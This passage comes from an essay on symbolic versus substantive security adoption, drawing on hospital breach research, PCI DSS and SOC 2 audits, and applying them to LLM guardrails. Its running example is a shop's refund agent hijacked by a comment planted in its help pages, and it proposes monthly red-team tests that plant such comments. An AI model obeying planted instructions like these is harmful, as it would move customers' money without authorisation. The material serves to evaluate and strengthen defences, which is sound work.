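In the substantive group, the odds of a breach rise with each extra technology, and by more than in the symbolic group. They should fall if integration made security technology work. Angst and colleagues acknowledge that substantive adopters showed no improvement, but argue that they benefited by keeping their risk steady. However, a steady risk across the group as a whole isn't evidence that the technologies kept it steady.

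More technology probably doesn't cause breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that well-known security systems may attract hackers, but hospitals with better tools may also notice more of their breaches. The paper cites an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered. If one hospital suffers ten breaches and finds one, while a better-equipped hospital suffers five and finds three, the second hospital will have more breaches on record even though it suffered half as many.

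How researchers count breaches also matters. Angst and colleagues counted a breach at a hospital chain against every hospital in it, because most hospitals in their data used systems that identify patients across the whole chain. They found 515 affected hospitals between 2005 and 2010, while Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. Angst's yearly total jumped from 9 hospitals in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37. A few breaches at large chains could produce that pattern, so the study may contain far fewer than 938 independent events.

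### Applying the distinction to guardrails

The hospital method would be hard to apply to guardrails. It needs years of publicly reported incidents, and a shop that loses $240 to a planted comment usually doesn't have to report it. A team with good monitoring would also report more attacks than a team without monitoring.

Unlike the hospital researchers, observability vendors can look directly at how customers use the product. For the shop, four records would be enough to tell the two kinds of adoption apart.

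| Record | Symbolic adoption | Substantive adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail's setting after 90 days | Still monitor-only, and nobody has reviewed the choice | Holds suspicious refunds, or someone has recorded a reason not to |
| Refund calls checked | One in six, because the guardrail is overloaded | Nearly all |
| Alerts | Unopened | Someone opens them within a day |
| After a real attack | Nothing changes | Staff delete the comment and limit refunds |

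These records don't depend on how many attacks happen, so a team wouldn't look careful just because it faced few of them. The records can still mislead, because an employee could open and close every alert without reading it, and a team that relies on a $20 refund limit might sensibly ignore its guardrail.

Staffing may be another useful sign. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022) applies Angst and colleagues' distinction to the security staff that companies hire after a breach. A salary costs more than a software feature included in a tracing plan, so a company is less likely to pay it only for appearances.

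Vendors could also measure the effect of audits. Suppose 35% of customers have blocking turned on three months before an audit, 60% in the week of the audit, and 36% three months after. The audit would have had almost no lasting effect, even though the auditor correctly recorded the customers' settings that week.

### Card payments and the months between audits

The same problem affects PCI DSS, the security standard that payment card companies require of businesses that handle cards. Large merchants typically have an outside assessor check them once a year, and a merchant can meet every requirement during the assessment and let one lapse the next month.

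Even a low rate of lapses adds up between annual audits. If every merchant passes its audit, 5% of those still complying lapse each month, and nobody fixes a lapse until the next audit, only 54% still comply at the end of the year. Averaged over the year, about a quarter of merchants hold a certificate while out of compliance.

This average is a baseline for judging investigators' reports that companies were out of compliance when thieves broke in. If lapses had no effect on security, about a quarter of breached companies would be out of compliance anyway. If the share were 80%, a company with a lapse would be about 12 times as likely to suffer a breach as one without. But part of that difference could arise because investigators who know there was a breach may search harder for a lapse than an ordinary assessor would.

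A guardrail can lapse in the same way. An engineer at the shop might switch it to monitor-only mode during a busy sale and forget to switch it back. If the platform keeps a dated record of settings, an auditor can check the whole year instead of one day.

### SOC 2 reports that look alike

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's assessment of how a company protects the data it handles for customers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period of time. The accountants follow standards set by the AICPA, their professional body in the United States.

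Many AI startups want a SOC 2 report because they can't sell to large companies without one. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes a compliance company that drove an illuminated truck around New York with the message that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2. The truck was an advertisement, but it shows what the company expected startups to worry about. A startup with a sales deadline has a reason to get the report quickly, whether or not it values the security.

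Dozens of software vendors now promise to speed up SOC audits, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*. Their tools connect to a customer's systems and collect evidence automatically, so the customer doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. Most of these vendors can't sign the audit report, so some refer customers to accounting firms in their networks. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, complains in the article that any five reports from some firms are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with those firms, but readers can check the claim by comparing several reports from the same firm.

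The best-known dispute involves Delve, a startup founded in 2023. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance in days instead of weeks or months. It also reports that Delve said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. In March, the anonymous article *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers, who allege that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical, including the grammatical errors.

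Delve denies issuing fake reports. According to TechInformed, the company says that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and security tests.

Similar wording alone would be weak evidence of fraud, because companies that use the same compliance tool and cloud provider may have many of the same controls, and accountants reuse standard text. The allegation that somebody wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance is much more serious, because an audit can't find a problem if its conclusion is written first. The accusers are anonymous and Delve disputes their account, so the allegation remains unproven.

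The dispute reached the LLM tools market through LiteLLM, the gateway that attackers compromised in March. TechInformed found that LiteLLM's website advertised certification for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, an international security standard. It also cited a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. On 30 March, LiteLLM said it would get certified again. A stricter audit might not have prevented the attack, which LiteLLM traced to a security scanner in its release process. But customers who chose LiteLLM partly for its certificates had learned little from them about that risk.

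### What the accountants are changing

The AICPA has responded by changing how accountants check each other's work. A report copied from another client's can look fine by itself. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA advises reviewers to compare several reports, often about five, when they see warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines. If the reviewer finds identical risk assessments and tests, the firm may have to change its procedures or pay for an outside review. Starting in June 2026, the AICPA planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients.

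Some vendors bundle compliance software with the audit and set the auditor's fee. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that this arrangement may compromise the auditor's independence, and so may relying on one vendor for most new clients. An auditor who depends on a vendor for work has a reason not to annoy the vendor's customers.

Observability companies that sell compliance features could face the same conflict of interest. If a platform supplied a customer's guardrail, collected the evidence that it worked and chose the auditor, nobody involved would gain by reporting that the guardrail had been in monitor-only mode all year. The customer can avoid this by hiring the auditor separately, and can still let the platform collect the evidence.

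The AICPA is also revising the criteria that accountants apply in SOC 2 audits, and comments on the draft are due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

### When a requirement improves protection

Kwon and Johnson also provide some of the best evidence against the critics. Kroll (2014), a company that investigates breaches, summarises their earlier study, which was based on surveys of hospitals' data security. They found that complying with rules such as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, improved protection at the hospitals with the worst security. Hospitals that kept a security plan and updated it regularly got far more from their spending.

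This fits the example of the 80 reluctant hospitals. A rule can force a hospital with almost no protection to reach a basic level, but it adds little at a hospital already above it. The three-person startup that has never considered prompt injection is more like the poorly protected hospital than a bank is, so a requirement might help the startup most.

How a rule is enforced also seems to matter. Angst and colleagues cite a study by Levin, which found that hospitals facing active inspections were more likely to adopt quality programmes substantively. They also describe an American law that paid hospitals for "meaningful use" of electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to use the right kind of system for a set share of the time, which ruled out the easiest form of symbolic adoption, buying a system and leaving it idle. Their study doesn't test whether this condition reduced breaches.

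HIPAA's security rule lets hospitals choose their own technologies. A small clinic can therefore avoid buying equipment meant for a large hospital, but an inspector has to judge whether each choice was reasonable. A rule for guardrails would involve the same trade-off. Requiring companies to protect customers from foreseeable attacks would be sensible, but compliance would be hard to verify. Requiring them only to own a guardrail would be easy to verify but nearly useless, because they could comply with a feature they never use. A requirement to check 99% of irreversible tool calls would be easier to enforce than the broad rule and much harder to meet with an unused feature.

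### Which of these safeguards LLM applications have

Some of the features that make a requirement effective already exist for LLM applications, though mostly in voluntary or limited forms.

| Feature | Example elsewhere | For LLM applications |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inspection | Hospital quality programmes | A new voluntary certification for AI agents |
| Credit for use | Payments for using electronic health records | Platforms can measure use, but the EU's logging duties don't require blocking |
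| Continuous checks | Automatic evidence for SOC 2 | Datadog's rule that checks whether Amazon's attack filter is set to block |
| A required outcome | – | The EU's new duty to prevent certain sexual images, which doesn't cover the shop's refunds |
| Liability | American banks' burden of proof in disputed withdrawals | State lawsuits over safety claims |

The certification dates from October 2026, when the AICPA joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It could help buyers who now have only a vendor's checklist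 to rely on. But it is voluntary, and startups in a hurry will have the same reasons to seek a quick, lenient auditor as they do with SOC 2.

Liability is developing through consumer-protection law. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok. The states accuse the companies of telling users their safeguards worked while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who hadn't consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). Virginia's case rests entirely on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges the product's design.

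If the states win their misrepresentation claims, companies will have a strong reason to find out whether a guardrail works before advertising it. They could also reduce their risk by advertising less, which would leave their customers no safer. Oregon's challenge to the design could improve safety more, because a company can't avoid it by saying less about its product.

The largest gap is the lack of outcome tests, which would be cheap to run for many applications. The shop could make a copy of its agent with a refund tool that moves no money, then plant 100 different comments in copies of its help pages each month. At 1.2 cents a request, the model calls would cost $1.20. If the guardrail stopped 90 of the 100 refunds, it would probably stop between 83% and 94% of attacks of that kind.

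The shop shouldn't let its guardrail vendor write the test comments, because the vendor could train its detector on them and pass the test without stopping other attacks. An auditor could instead write new comments each month and keep them secret until after the test.
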